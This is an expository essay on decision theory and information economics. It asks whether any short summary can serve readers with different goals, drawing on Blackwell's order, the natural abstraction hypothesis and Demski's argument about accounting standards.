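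Omniprediction works because everyone has agreed beforehand which outcome to predict. If the outcome is whether the dam will stay within budget, a good forecast serves everyone who cares only about the budget but is useless to Reader B. The agent doesn't need to know how bad each mistake would be for the reader, but it does need to know what the reader's question is about, just as the information bottleneck requires a relevance variable.

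The agent could instead forecast the whole state. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) extends the method to outcomes with more than two classes, so each of the dam's four states could be a class. But an agent that knows the state would give it a probability of 1, which is the same as reporting the full facts and takes two bits.

Forecasting a numerical outcome can also require more than one number. Gopalan and colleagues give the example of a quantity that is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. The best single estimate is the mean (0.54) under squared error and the median (about 0.83) under absolute error. (They print the mean as 0.45, which doesn't match their own numbers.) Neither estimate can be calculated from the other. The predictor in *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of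 Convex Functions* (2024) therefore reports a set of statistics that is sufficient for the losses in the class.

The theory doesn't limit the forecast to a few messages either. If the agent in the drilling example could send only one bit, it would still have to choose between its two readers' thresholds.

### Readers whose best action rises with the state

If the agent can rule out some readers, it can rank more pairs of summaries. Quah and Strulovici's *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order* describes a result that Lehmann proved in 1988 for decisions whose states and actions both have a natural order. In each state, the reader's utility rises to a peak and then falls as the action increases, and the peak moves to higher actions in higher states. Choosing the height of a flood wall is such a decision, because a higher flood calls for a higher wall.

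The result applies to summaries whose higher messages are relatively more likely in higher states. Let $H(m\mid s)$ and $G(m\mid s)$ be the probabilities that summaries $\sigma$ and $\tau$ send a message no higher than $m$ in state $s$. When the messages are continuous, $\sigma$ ranks above $\tau$ in Lehmann's order if

$$H^{-1}\big(G(m\mid s)\mid s\big)\ \text{ rises, or at least never falls, as } s \text{ increases, for every } m.$$

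This expression is the message of $\sigma$ that has the same percentile in state $s$ as message $m$ has under $\tau$. Reading $\sigma$ is therefore like reading $\tau$ with its messages shifted up in high states and down in low ones. This shift helps anyone who should take higher actions in higher states.

*Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2022) mentions Lehmann's example of two measurements with uniform noise that Blackwell's order can't rank. Suppose a pipe in a long borehole has a leak that is equally likely to be at any depth. One gauge gives the leak's depth to within 2 metres and another to within 3 metres, with all errors in those ranges equally likely. The 2-metre gauge ranks higher in Lehmann's order, so it is at least as good for a reader who must decide how far down to send a plug.

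But suppose the rock alternates between 2-metre bands of clay and sandstone, and another reader must choose a sealant to suit the rock around the leak. The 2-metre gauge leaves a 4-metre range, which always contains equal amounts of clay and sandstone, so this reader can only guess. The 3-metre gauge leaves a 6-metre range, up to two-thirds of which may be one kind of rock, so the reader chooses correctly about 58% of the time. Blackwell's order must take into account this reader's preference for the less accurate gauge, but Lehmann's order excludes it because the right sealant changes back and forth with depth.

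Quah and Strulovici extend the result to a wider class of utility functions and apply it to investors who pool their money with one fund manager. The manager divides the fund between a safe and a risky asset, and each investor's return is proportional to their contribution. A manager who is better informed than another, in Lehmann's sense, can choose portfolios that give every investor at least as much expected utility as the other manager's would. So one source of information can be better for a whole group of people with different attitudes to risk.

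The agent still has to know the order of the states, which may depend on the readers. Di Tillio and colleagues describe a firm that does best under a centrist parliament, worse under a right-wing one and worst under a left-wing one. An opinion poll that places voters from left to right uses a different order from the firm's. They prove that, for a source with two messages and three states, Lehmann's kind of restriction adds nothing to Blackwell's ranking if the messages don't follow the readers' order.

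No single order of the dam's states suits both A and B. A needs the two within-budget states together at one end, and B needs the same for the two states that spare the habitat. One order does suit both A and C, but they still disagree about Cost and Both-good.

Restricting the readers also has a drawback. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (Yang and Yang, 2026) proves that if readers update by Bayes' rule, no order that ranks strictly more pairs than Blackwell's can be described both in terms of value to readers and in terms of processing messages. To have both descriptions, an order would have to hold for any reader who could choose, after seeing the message, between two decision problems already in its class. Starting with payoffs from single actions, this condition brings in every decision problem. An agent that relies on Lehmann's order therefore can't justify its choice by showing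 that someone could produce one summary from the other.

### Guaranteeing a share of the value

Another way to rank more summaries is to keep every reader and ask for less. Kim and Obara (2026), in *Weighted Garbling*, look for summaries that guarantee every reader at least a fixed share of what another summary would give them. A summary $\tau$ is a *weighted garbling* of $\sigma$ if there are weights $\gamma_m\ge 0$ and garbling probabilities $g$, neither of which depends on the state, such that

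$$\tau(m'\mid s)=\sum_m \gamma_m\,g(m'\mid m)\,\sigma(m\mid s).$$

With all the weights equal to 1, this is an ordinary garbling. The *size* $\beta$ is the smallest possible value of the largest weight. Kim and Obara prove that, compared with no information, the gain from $\sigma$ is at least $1/\beta$ of the gain from $\tau$ in every decision problem, and that no larger fraction holds in all of them. Multiplying a reader's utilities by a constant doesn't change this ratio, so the agent doesn't need to put different readers' utilities on a common scale.

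Of the two rock surveys, Sure-or-Blank is correct 70% of the time and otherwise blank, while Nine-in-Ten is correct 90% of the time. If we set aside one-eighth of all cases, all of them blanks, Sure-or-Blank answers 80% of the rest. A reader can then reproduce Nine-in-Ten exactly by tossing a coin for each remaining blank. The size is therefore 8/7, and every reader gets at least seven-eighths as much gain from Sure-or-Blank as from Nine-in-Ten. A reader who must classify the rock at even odds gets exactly that share, because Sure-or-Blank raises the chance of being right from 0.5 to 0.85 and Nine-in-Ten raises it to 0.9.

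The guarantee does not hold in the other direction, because Nine-in-Ten is worth nothing to the cautious reader. When there are finitely many messages, Kim and Obara's test is whether every posterior that $\tau$ can produce is a weighted average of posteriors that $\sigma$ can produce. With even prior odds, Sure-or-Blank produces probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and Nine-in-Ten produces 0.1 and 0.9. Both 0.1 and 0.9 are weighted averages of 0 and 1, but no weighted average of 0.1 and 0.9 equals 0 or 1.

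The higher-ranked source does at least as well outright if the reader can use it many times before acting. Kim and Obara prove this for problems in which the state changes over time and the reader makes one irreversible choice before a deadline, provided the deadline is distant enough and the reader's initial beliefs meet a regularity condition. For instance, an employer interviewing many applicants in turn can ask questions that usually reveal nothing and wait for an applicant who gives a clearly good answer.

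Weighted garbling doesn't help an agent choose between partitions, because it ranks exactly the same pairs of partitions as Blackwell's order. Each message of a partition rules out every state outside its group, so the resulting posterior is an average of posteriors from another partition only if the message's group is a union of that partition's groups. Cost and Both-good therefore remain unranked.

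## Do different goals in the same world call for the same summary?

The compromises described so far start from a list of possible readers or a restriction on their utility functions. Readers might also agree on a summary because they live in the same world. A tank of gas holds a vast number of particles. *Public Static*, a post on how to formalise abstraction, points out that a few statistics, such as the number of particles and their average energy, are enough to predict the pressure very precisely. An engineer who wants the tank to hold and a saboteur who wants it to burst both need to predict the pressure, so they would ask for the same statistics.

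### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposes that much of the world is like this. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* makes three claims:

- For most systems, the information that matters far away is much lower-dimensional than the system itself, meaning that far fewer numbers can describe it.
- These short summaries are the objects and concepts that people ordinarily use.
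- A wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, learn to use approximately the same summaries.

The first claim amounts to saying that a short sufficient statistic exists for whatever is far away. If $X$ is the full state of the system, $f(X)$ is the summary and $Y$ is everything distant, then

$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X)).$$

As with any sufficient statistic, a reader who cares only about $Y$ and their own action loses nothing by receiving $f(X)$ instead of $X$. If $f(X)$ also fits the message budget, the agent needs to know only that the reader cares about distant things.

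In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth explains why $f(X)$ should be small. In a world like ours, things interact directly only with their neighbours, so a system's influence has to cross a series of nested boundaries. Each crossing can lose information about the system but can't restore any. The amount of information therefore levels off, and whatever survives over a long distance must pass from one boundary to the next almost perfectly. He calls this the *telephone theorem*. A water bottle contains around $10^{24}$ particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe its lid.

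Wentworth says the theorem is about information and not yet about agents. Relevance also depends on where the reader is. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Wentworth agreed that different directions can give different abstractions. So two readers who care only about distant effects could still need different summaries of the same house.

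Supporters of the hypothesis can accept that lossy compression depends on what the reader wants and still argue that some compressions serve far more purposes than others. A DNA sequence written in a four-letter alphabet is useful for a great many goals, while an MD5 hash of that sequence, a 128-bit fingerprint calculated from it, is useful for very few. The idea that objects continue to exist when nobody is looking at them helps with almost any goal, but the concept of the Golgi apparatus, a structure inside cells, helps with only some. *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* borrows Dennett's example of the "center point of America", which has half the population on each side. Anybody can define this point, but it has little use.

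These examples show that some summaries are much more useful than others, but they don't show that one short summary is best. Anyone with the DNA string can calculate the hash, so the hash is a garbling of the string, and Blackwell's theorem already ranks the string above it. The string is also far longer, so a fair test would compare the hash with other 128-bit summaries. A doctor looking for a hereditary disease would choose different bits from a detective trying to identify a suspect.

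### Readers who share their outcomes

The post *Natural Abstraction*, by paulom, examines what the world would have to be like for readers with different goals to prefer the same summary. It does not assume that Wentworth's hypothesis is true.

Limiting the features of the world that readers may care about isn't enough. They will then agree on the minimal sufficient statistic for those features, but if the budget is any smaller, *Natural Abstraction* shows that no single summary of that size is best for all of them. The readers also need to share the consequences of their actions. Let $T(w \mid s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to outcome $w$, and suppose that each reader cares only about the outcome, to which they assign a value $v(w)$. Then

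$$u(s,a)=\sum_w T(w \mid s,a)\,v(w).$$

Readers can have any values $v$, but they all face the same $T$. With a given summary, each policy produces a probability distribution over outcomes. One summary is at least as good as another for every $v$ if and only if a reader can use it to produce every distribution that the other makes possible. The proof uses a separating hyperplane, as in Blackwell's theorem. A garbling still can't be better than the original, but one summary can now rank above another that is not a garbling of it.

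In the dam example, readers share the same world but can still want different summaries. Rejecting the dam always leads to the same outcome, but approving it leads to a different outcome in each of the four states, and readers can value those outcomes however they like. So for any division of the states into two groups, some reader wants exactly that division. For readers to agree on a summary, different combinations of state and action must lead to the same outcomes.

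### Agreement at four messages and at five

*Natural Abstraction* gives an example in which this happens, retold here with a relief depot. The depot stocks ten kinds of goods and will ship one. Its access code consists of one of four letters and one of five digits, and all twenty codes are equally likely. The agent knows the code. The reader names a good and enters either the letter or the digit. The depot ships the good only if the entry is correct, but the letter keypad is faulty and rejects a correct letter 1% of the time.

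| Part of the code reported | Chance of getting the chosen good with four messages | With five messages |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 99% | 99.2% |
| Digit | 80% | 100% |

With four messages, the agent can report the letter exactly, but two of the five digits must share a message. With five, it can report the digit exactly. If it reports the letter instead, it does best to use the fifth message to single out one digit, which raises the chance to 99.2%. Every reader who wants any of the goods therefore prefers the letter at four messages and the digit at five. Readers who would rather receive nothing can enter a letter that isn't in use, so they don't need a summary.

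The readers agree on the best summary because they differ only about what to order, and every order requires the same code. That summary is the letter when the agent has four messages and the digit when it has five, and the letter gives no information about the digit. An earlier example showed that one extra message can completely change the best summary for a single reader, and here it does so for every reader. Reporting only the letter with five messages would leave readers one percentage point worse off, while trying to report the digit with four would leave them 19 points worse off.

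In another of paulom's examples, the agreement breaks down as the budget grows. Suppose the code is now only a letter, again one of four, and one of the ten goods is waiting at the loading bay, which gives 40 equally likely states. With the right letter, a standard order for any good succeeds 99% of the time. An express order with the right letter always succeeds if the chosen good is at the bay, and otherwise the depot ships nothing.

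With four messages, everyone again wants the letter. With five, a reader who wants blankets would use the extra message to learn that, say, the letter is A and blankets are at the bay. A reader who wants water would use it to learn the same about water. No five-message summary is best for both, and complete agreement returns only when the agent has 40 messages and can report the exact state. (*Natural Abstraction* puts the return at 14 messages, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

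This disagreement hardly matters to the readers. Someone who wants only blankets gets them 99% of the time if told the letter and 99.1% of the time with the full facts. Even a reader who would be happy with any good succeeds 99% of the time with the letter, compared with every time with the full facts. The letter is therefore nearly canonical at any budget of four messages or more. It is also a useful starting point for a longer report, because the best larger summaries all subdivide the groups it creates.

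As paulom says, natural abstractions would have to behave this way to be useful in practice. But paulom designed the depot's rules to produce the agreement, and the example doesn't show how often real decisions resemble it. They are most likely to do so when the reader's goal is settled and the missing facts are about how to achieve it. In the dam example, by contrast, the facts determine what the reader will get, so people with different values want to know different things.

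### What most readers would prefer

An agent might be content with a summary that most possible readers prefer, where each reader is represented by a utility function. *Natural Abstraction* shows that comparing summaries in pairs by majority preference can produce a cycle, in which most readers prefer the first summary to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. It therefore evaluates a summary by its average value over all readers and by the probability that it is the best available.

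Both measures require a probability distribution over utility functions. The post assumes only that the distribution is *symmetric*, meaning that swapping the values of any two outcomes gives an equally likely utility function. It then proves that one summary does at least as well as another on average, under every symmetric distribution, if some relabelling of the outcomes turns everything attainable with the second into something attainable with the first. For instance, a summary that lets the reader obtain blankets or water does at least as well on average as one that lets them obtain only medicine, because swapping the labels "medicine" and "water" turns the second summary's only option into one of the first's.

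The post also gives a condition under which one summary is several times as likely as another to be better. Suppose one depot stocks three goods and another stocks a fourth, and the agent can reveal the code for only one depot. The first depot offers three copies of the second's opportunity, one for each good. Under any symmetric distribution, a reader is then at least three times as likely to be better off with the first code as with the second, leaving aside readers for whom the codes are equally good.

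This reasoning comes from Turner's theorems on power-seeking, which show that agents with widely different goals tend to prefer choices that leave more outcomes achievable. *Natural Abstraction* treats choosing a summary as one such choice, because information about how to control many outcomes is useful to readers who want very different things.

The argument depends heavily on the symmetry assumption, though, and the dam example shows what that assumption leaves out. Suppose that the sixteen readers considered earlier, who each want the dam in a different set of states, are equally likely. Cost, Habitat and Match then each have an average value of 0.25, while the four summaries that single out one state each average 0.3125. Match therefore does as well as Cost. This follows from a general result in the post that all partitions with the same group sizes tie if every relabelling of the states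 is allowed.

Real overseers are much more likely to want a cheap dam than an expensive one. An agent that uses this knowledge can tell Cost from Match, but it then relies on information about its readers' values. Similarly, paulom holds that the distribution that matters in practice is the one we actually believe in, and that symmetric distributions are only a first step. The results support what the post calls the *weak natural abstraction principle*, that most agents usually prefer some abstractions to others. The post describes this principle as obviously true and says that a practically useful version would have to show that most agents converge on a small number of abstractions.

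### When the natural summary is too long

A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* asks what happens when the low-dimensional summary still has too many dimensions for the reader, and suggests that values may matter most then. The tank of gas supports this view. Suppose the temperature and pressure are all that matters outside the tank, but the agent can send only one bit. A safety inspector wants to know whether the pressure is above the tank's limit, while a technician who must keep the gas cold wants to know whether the temperature is too high. Neither needs the positions of the particles, so the agent can easily leave those out, but it still has to choose which of the two people to inform.

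A reply in the same discussion argues that a person can use an abstraction without having all of its content in mind. For example, people can talk about the DNA sequence typical of a kind of tree, and about what they could predict from it, without knowing the sequence. *Natural Abstraction* calls this plausible but raises the question of whether some concepts are too large for even a pointer to them to fit in a person's mind, or have implications too complicated to reason about separately. A pointer is also of limited use to someone who has to decide immediately. If the agent tells Reader B that an assessment of the habitat exists, B still doesn't know whether the habitat will survive.

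### Concepts that depend on people

The second claim of the hypothesis, that natural summaries match human concepts, is more plausible for physical objects than for moral ideas. The commenter who asked about budgets contrasts the concept of a tree, which depends mostly on trees, with the concept of justice. Game theory may supply some natural abstractions related to justice, but the human concept probably also depends on social instincts with a long and partly accidental evolutionary history. An agent could study a dam thoroughly and still not know what compensation its overseer would consider fair for the people the dam displaces.

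People's work and tools also affect their concepts. Another commenter describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a third island during a voyage and track its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it is sometimes entirely imaginary. The navigators, in turn, had great difficulty understanding maps drawn from above, even though both groups were thinking about the same ocean. *Convergence of abstractions* raises the question of whether such differences are mistakes or follow from different goals, and mentions disputes over whether a colour is blue or green and over how "freedom" applies to a situation.

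The main defence of the hypothesis in that discussion is that natural abstractions form an approximately discrete set, with gaps between them. People on a tropical island may never need the concept of snow, but two people who have it won't have subtly different versions of it. On this view, values affect which concepts someone uses but not which are available. The reply's evidence is that people can learn a word's meaning from very few examples. Wentworth makes the same argument on AXRP, using a baby who learns the word "apple". There are $2^{2^{1,000,000}}$ ways to divide all possible million-bit images into apples and everything else, so a learner with no prior idea of what a concept is like would need an impossible number of examples.

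Critics in the discussion doubt that the gaps exist, since a small change in someone's values or senses could change their concepts slightly. The reply is that concepts are like clusters of points on a graph. Different methods may draw a cluster's edges differently, but they will find the same two, three or six clusters, not a continuous range of alternatives.

Even if the defence is right, it doesn't provide a canonical short summary. "Within budget" and "habitat" may both be natural concepts that A and B understand in the same way, but A still wants the agent to report on one and B on the other. The hypothesis would give the agent and its readers a shared vocabulary, but when the summary must be short, the agent also has to choose which words to use, and on this account that choice depends on the readers' values.

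### Convergence for other reasons

Wentworth also argues that low-dimensional summaries must be common, because otherwise science could not work as it does. One commenter accepts that such summaries are useful but questions whether they are unique, because the same science can have rival schools. The commenter distinguishes a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a stronger "unique abstraction hypothesis", and only the stronger one would imply that a canonical summary exists.

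A more recent post, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, separates the fact that minds converge from Wentworth's explanation for it. It proposes that different systems arrive at the same abstractions when they learn from similar data under similar pressures, especially pressure to save memory and computation. It compares them to sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar shapes because both needed to swim fast. That convergence depended on both having a backbone, and squid, which hunt in the sea without one, look quite different. Abstractions might likewise stop converging if the learner's design or training changed.

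The post's main evidence comes from image recognition. Standard classifiers agree with people about ordinary photographs, but a change that people barely notice can make a classifier confidently label an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on each image at several resolutions at once and required consistent answers. These classifiers were harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled them made sense to people. For example, the change that made an elephant register as a dinosaur turned it green and added spikes. Producing human-like categories therefore depended on the design of the classifier as well as the training images.

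Some readers of the post question whether the two hypotheses differ. One argues that the pressures to predict well and use resources efficiently are close to universal, so natural abstraction requires only convergence under those pressures. The difference matters more in unusual cases. If an agent and its overseer share the concept "safe" only because they learned from similar examples, they may agree about ordinary dams but disagree about an unusual one. The agent's report that the unusual dam is safe could then mislead the overseer, even though neither has changed how they use the word.

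Direct tests of Wentworth's hypothesis have been small. A research summary quoted under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes a simulated network of random variables in which each variable depended linearly on others, with some noise. Two distant regions of 110 variables each shared only about three to ten dimensions of information, depending on how one counts. Replacing one of the regions with another left two of three dimensions unchanged. This supports the claim that little information matters far away, and suggests that readers in different places can need some of the same information. It is not evidence about human concepts, because people have no concepts for parts of a random network.

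Another proposed test was to simulate physical objects and check whether the features with the most lasting effects correspond to things people would recognise, such as a wheel. A volunteer built a simple version with hundreds of particles, but the calculated effects grew without limit even when the objects looked stable, possibly because of chaotic motion at the smallest scale.

Many trained AI systems learn with the same objective, so evidence that they form similar concepts may not apply to systems with different goals. Princeton's *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, a blog post about how minds and models generalise, explains that lossy compression keeps the structure relevant to the goal and discards other detail. Two systems trained to predict the same text might therefore keep the same information because they share a goal. To test whether different goals call for the same summary,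 a researcher would have to give systems different goals in the same environment, limit each to a few messages, and compare what they keep.

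## What happens when people try to write one report for every reader?

A company's annual accounts compress a huge number of transactions into a few statements, and shareholders, banks, suppliers and tax officials all get the same ones. In the 1970s, accounting scholars argued over whether any method of preparing accounts could be best for all these readers, and one of them used Blackwell's theorem to show that none could.

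### Demski's theorem

Demski (1973), in *The General Impossibility of Normative Accounting Standards*, noted that most attempts to explain which accounting method to use relied on standards such as relevance, usefulness, objectivity, fairness and verifiability. He treated each method as a source of information about the company, so choosing a method means choosing a summary. By Blackwell's theorem, one method is at least as good as another for every user only if someone could produce the second method's report from the first's. Demski concluded that no set of standards can identify the method a user would most prefer without taking account of that user's beliefs and preferences.

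Suppose an accountant scores every method for relevance, objectivity and the rest, and adds up the weighted scores. The totals rank every pair of methods, but Blackwell's order leaves many pairs unranked. For each of those pairs, some possible user prefers the method with the lower total. Changing the weights changes which users disagree with the ranking, but no set of weights satisfies every possible user.

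For example, a company might own a warehouse that cost either 6 million or 10 million, with even odds, and would now sell for one of the same two amounts. The cost and the selling price are equal with probability 0.8. The accounts have room for one figure, either the original cost, taken from the invoice, or a valuer's estimate of the selling price, which is right 90% of the time. A lender who would take the warehouse as security gains 1 by lending if it would sell for 10 million and loses 1 if it would sell for 6 million. A shareholder who is considering whether to challenge the managers over their spending gains 1 by challenging them if they paid 10 million and loses 1 if they paid 6 million.

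| Figure in the accounts | Value to the lender | Value to the shareholder |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Estimated selling price | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The original cost is more objective and easier to verify, because anyone can check the invoice, but the lender still does better with the estimate. The choice also depends on the lender's beliefs. A lender who thought the two amounts were equal with probability 0.95 would get 0.45 from the original cost and would prefer it to the estimate. If the lender could cheaply commission an exact valuation, it would need neither figure.

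Printing both figures solves the problem here, and some accountants have proposed statements with several columns, each on a different basis. But every extra column takes some of the reader's attention, and a reader with time for only one figure still needs to know which column to read.

### Chambers's reply

Chambers, an Australian accounting scholar, replied that if Demski's proof was sound, accounting could not be a reasoned discipline, universities should stop teaching it, and it should no longer count as a learned profession. He accepted that accountants had not yet agreed on an ideal method, but pointed out that chemists had not agreed about combustion a little over 200 years earlier. He thought accounting might resolve its confusion as chemistry had, unless Demski's theorem held.

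The comparison works for disagreements about facts. If two accountants disagree about what a warehouse would sell for, they can look for more evidence. But the lender and the shareholder agree about every probability and still want different figures, so more evidence of this kind would not settle their disagreement. The theorem still leaves accountants with things to teach. They can reject a method that is a garbling of another that costs the same, measure how reliable an estimate is, and work out which method suits a particular user.

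In his rejoinder, Demski described Chambers as believing that one form of accounting is preferred to all others, and that the rest should be ranked by how closely they approach it. Demski's own analysis started from people's preferences, beliefs and opportunities, and did not assume a universally preferred form.

Blackwell's order has an ideal, the full facts, but accountants run into trouble when they have to rank the methods that fall short of it. In the warehouse example, the full facts are worth 0.5 to each user. The original cost falls short by 0.2 for the lender and by nothing for the shareholder, while the estimate falls short by 0.1 for the lender and 0.26 for the shareholder. The two users would therefore disagree about which method is closer to the ideal.

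Chambers favoured valuing assets at their current selling prices, because anyone who acts in a market needs to know what their assets would sell for. Everyone may well be able to use this figure, but that doesn't make it the most useful single figure for everyone. Even an exact selling price would be worth only 0.3 to the shareholder, compared with 0.5 for the original cost.

### Cushing's optimal principle

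In 1977, Cushing proposed a test that doesn't require agreement among all possible users. According to Bejan's published comment on Cushing's article, Cushing called an accounting principle optimal if it gives every user an expected payoff at least as high as any alternative would, with the principles used in other areas of controversy unchanged. If the only users of the warehouse figure are lenders like the one above, the estimate passes. If the shareholder also reads the accounts, neither figure passes, because each user does better with a different one.

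The condition about other areas is also a problem because one piece of information can be useless without another. Reader A in the dam example cares only whether the dam is within budget. Suppose one accounting principle governs whether the report mentions the habitat, and another governs whether it mentions that the two facts agree. Neither disclosure helps A on its own, but together they reveal whether the dam is within budget. If the report contains neither, changing only one principle doesn't help A, so by Cushing's test the report is optimal for A in both areas.

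According to Bejan, Cushing's main claim was that if individuals are rational and the information is public, only the users of financial statements need to be considered. Bejan's comment examines what a person's choice to use information implies and what effects making it public can have. A rational person who receives information privately can always ignore it, so it can't make them worse off. Public information is different because it also changes what other people do.

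The economist Jack Hirshleifer described one such effect in 1971. Suppose two investors each own a company, and one of the companies will win a contract worth 100, with even odds. Each investor's utility is the square root of their wealth. Without further information, they swap half their shares, so each is certain to have 50 and a utility of about 7.1. If the accounts reveal the winner before they can trade, the winner's owner refuses to swap. Before the accounts are published, each investor therefore has an even chance of ending up with 100 or nothing, which is an expected utility of 5. Blackwell's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the reader has the same options whatever the message. A public summary can therefore rank higher in Blackwell's order and still leave every reader worse off.

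A later answer to Demski restricts the setting instead of the users. *Is Accounting an Information Science?* (2017) derives a consistent ranking of information systems, in which a company's accounting rate of return equals the amount of information it has. According to the paper, this contradicts the general result only because of three restrictions it places on the environment in which accounting operates. The gambler whose wealth grew in step with the number of bits in the summary was a similar special case.

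### How standard-setters choose their readers

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) sets accounting standards for the United States, and the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) sets them for many other countries. Each has a conceptual framework, a statement of the objectives and ideas that guide its detailed rules. The boards began a joint revision of their frameworks in 2004 and in 2010 issued chapters on the objective of financial reporting and the qualities of useful information. The IASB made limited changes to those chapters in 2018. The FASB completed its own framework in July 2024 (Bramwell, 2024, *FASB Wraps Up Work on Its Conceptual Framework By Issuing Final Chapter*).

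Both boards start by naming a reader. In the IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting*, the IASB defines the *primary users* of financial reports as existing and potential investors, lenders and other creditors. It chooses this group because many of them can't require a company to give them information directly and must rely on published reports. Managers also want the information but can get it inside the company. Regulators and members of the public may find the reports useful, but are not the primary audience.

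The FASB's 2010 chapter, *Objective, Usefulness, and Limitations of General Purpose Financial Reporting*, lists the users' decisions as buying, selling or holding shares and debt, and providing or settling loans. These decisions depend on the returns that users expect, which depend on the amount, timing and uncertainty of the company's future net cash inflows. Users therefore need to know about the company's resources, how well its managers have used them, and the claims against the company.

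The boards use standards such as relevance only after this. The IFRS Foundation's board considers information relevant if it can make a difference to users' decisions. Information is *material*, or important enough to include, if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the primary users' decisions about a particular company. The board says it therefore cannot set one numerical threshold for every company. Both definitions depend on the reader and the decision as well as the information.

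Neutrality is similarly limited. The IASB forbids preparers to slant information to make users receive it more or less favourably, but says neutral information can still have a purpose and influence behaviour. If a report gives the warehouse's selling price, neutrality requires an honest estimate, even if the managers hoped for a higher one. But it does not determine whether the report should give the selling price or the original cost.

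While revising their objective, the boards considered whether they needed a primary user at all. *The primary user group entity perspective and parent company approach*, an IFRS Foundation staff paper, warned that without one the framework could become "unduly abstract or vague". Most people who responded to the draft agreed, but a few objected that the boards might ignore everyone else's needs. The Publish What You Pay group of respondents argued that by choosing the primary users it did, the IASB had failed in its duty to consider the special needs of emerging economies.

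### Does naming the reader refute Demski?

The boards have produced workable standards, so Chambers was right that accounting could continue as an organised discipline. But they conceded most of Demski's argument, because they supplied what he said was missing. They decided whose decisions matter and what those decisions depend on, and then judged the information by its usefulness for those decisions.

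Choosing investors and lenders as the readers also reduces the remaining disagreement, because both care about the company's future cash. Suppose a company will have 0, 100 or 200 in cash, with equal odds, and owes its lender the first 100. A lender gains 1 by renewing the loan if the company will have at least 100 and loses 2 if it will have nothing. An investor gains 2 by buying shares if the company will have 200 and loses 1 otherwise. If they know only these odds, neither can expect to gain by renewing or buying.

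| One-bit report | Value to the lender | Value to the investor |
|---|---|---|
| Whether cash will be at least 100 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Whether cash will be 200 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Full facts | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The lender and the investor each get half as much value from the other's report as they would from the full facts. In the dam example, Reader B gets nothing from a report written for Reader A, so agreeing on which outcome to report helps a lot. But the accountant still has to choose between the lender's threshold and the investor's.

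Both boards acknowledge that individual primary users have different and possibly conflicting needs, and say they will try to provide the set of information that meets the needs of the "maximum number" of them. A company may add information that is most useful to a smaller group.

"Maximum number" is not a neutral rule, because its result depends on what counts as meeting a need. Take 100 readers of the dam report, of whom 40 are like Reader A, 35 like B and 25 like C, who wants the dam only if both facts are good. If meeting a need means giving the reader everything the full facts would, the rule selects Cost, which satisfies 40 people and gives the other 60 nothing. If it means giving the reader some benefit, the rule selects Both-good, which helps all 100. Both-good also has the higher average value (0.25 versus 0.2). Under either meaning, the rule gives equal weight to a reader with a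 small investment and one with a pension at stake.

Primary users have also disagreed about what the reports are for. According to the IFRS Foundation's summary of responses to its draft *Conceptual Framework*, most users who commented on the matter wanted more prominence for stewardship, which is how well managers have looked after the company's resources. A few British users went further and objected to treating stewardship as just one part of the information needed for decisions about providing resources. This is much like the disagreement over the warehouse, where the original cost helps someone checking on the managers and the selling price helps someone deciding whether to lend.

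The list of readers can also change. The Journal of Accountancy's *FASB issues new chapter of conceptual framework* quotes the FASB describing its users as investors, lenders, donors and other resource providers. A donor to a charity doesn't expect a financial return, so a report on future cash inflows may not tell them what they most want to know. Young (2006), in *Making up users*, traces how standard-setters built up particular ideas of the user in their own documents and connected them to accounting standards. She describes the resulting purpose of financial reports as "very particular and narrow". On this account, the boards helped to create the reader they write for, as well as observing who reads accounts and what they need.

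Even when they name a reader, the frameworks don't automatically produce standards. In the basis for conclusions to the IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2022), the IASB says it included the factors it weighs when making judgements because its concepts may lead to no single answer or to conflicting ones. The board can also depart from the framework when the objective of financial reporting requires it. Some respondents thought this described judgements instead of setting out fundamental concepts, and the board answered that the framework was a practical tool.

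### Agreeing on who decides

People who want different reports might still agree on who should choose between them. In *The Role of Central Rulemaking in Corporate Financial Reporting*, Gaa (1981) argues that everyone in the securities markets, acting only in their own interest, would accept a central rule-maker to settle disagreements about what companies should disclose.

Gaa was answering economists who doubted that markets needed a rule-maker. Gonedes had shown that if groups of investors could buy information from managers in an ideal market, the result would be efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Gaa objects that this proof assumes away the reasons for having a rule-maker. Managers apparently use their control over information to investors' disadvantage. Financial information is also a *public good*, which many people can use once it is available,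 whoever paid for it. Reaching a collective decision about disclosure is costly too, whether through a market or a rule-maker.

It is harder to explain why managers would agree, because forcing companies to disclose more tends to move wealth from managers to investors, so managers can expect to lose from some of the rules. Gaa's answer is to treat the rule-maker as part of a market's constitution, which people can accept for its overall benefits even if they expect to dislike some of the rule-maker's decisions. He claims only that they would agree to such a rule-maker under his conditions, not that every rule-maker would be better than every market.

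If Gaa is right, a report can be acceptable to all its readers without being the best for each. The lender and the shareholder could both accept a board's decision to print the warehouse's original cost, even though the lender would then expect to gain 0.3 from the accounts instead of 0.4.

### Summaries of texts

Researchers on automatic summarising reached a view close to Demski's. In *Automatic summarizing: factors and directions* (1999), the British computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones argued that nobody can judge a summary properly without considering its purpose. By purpose she meant who the summary is for, what they will use it for, and in what situation. A summary that helps a scientist decide whether to read a paper may be no use to someone who needs the paper's results.

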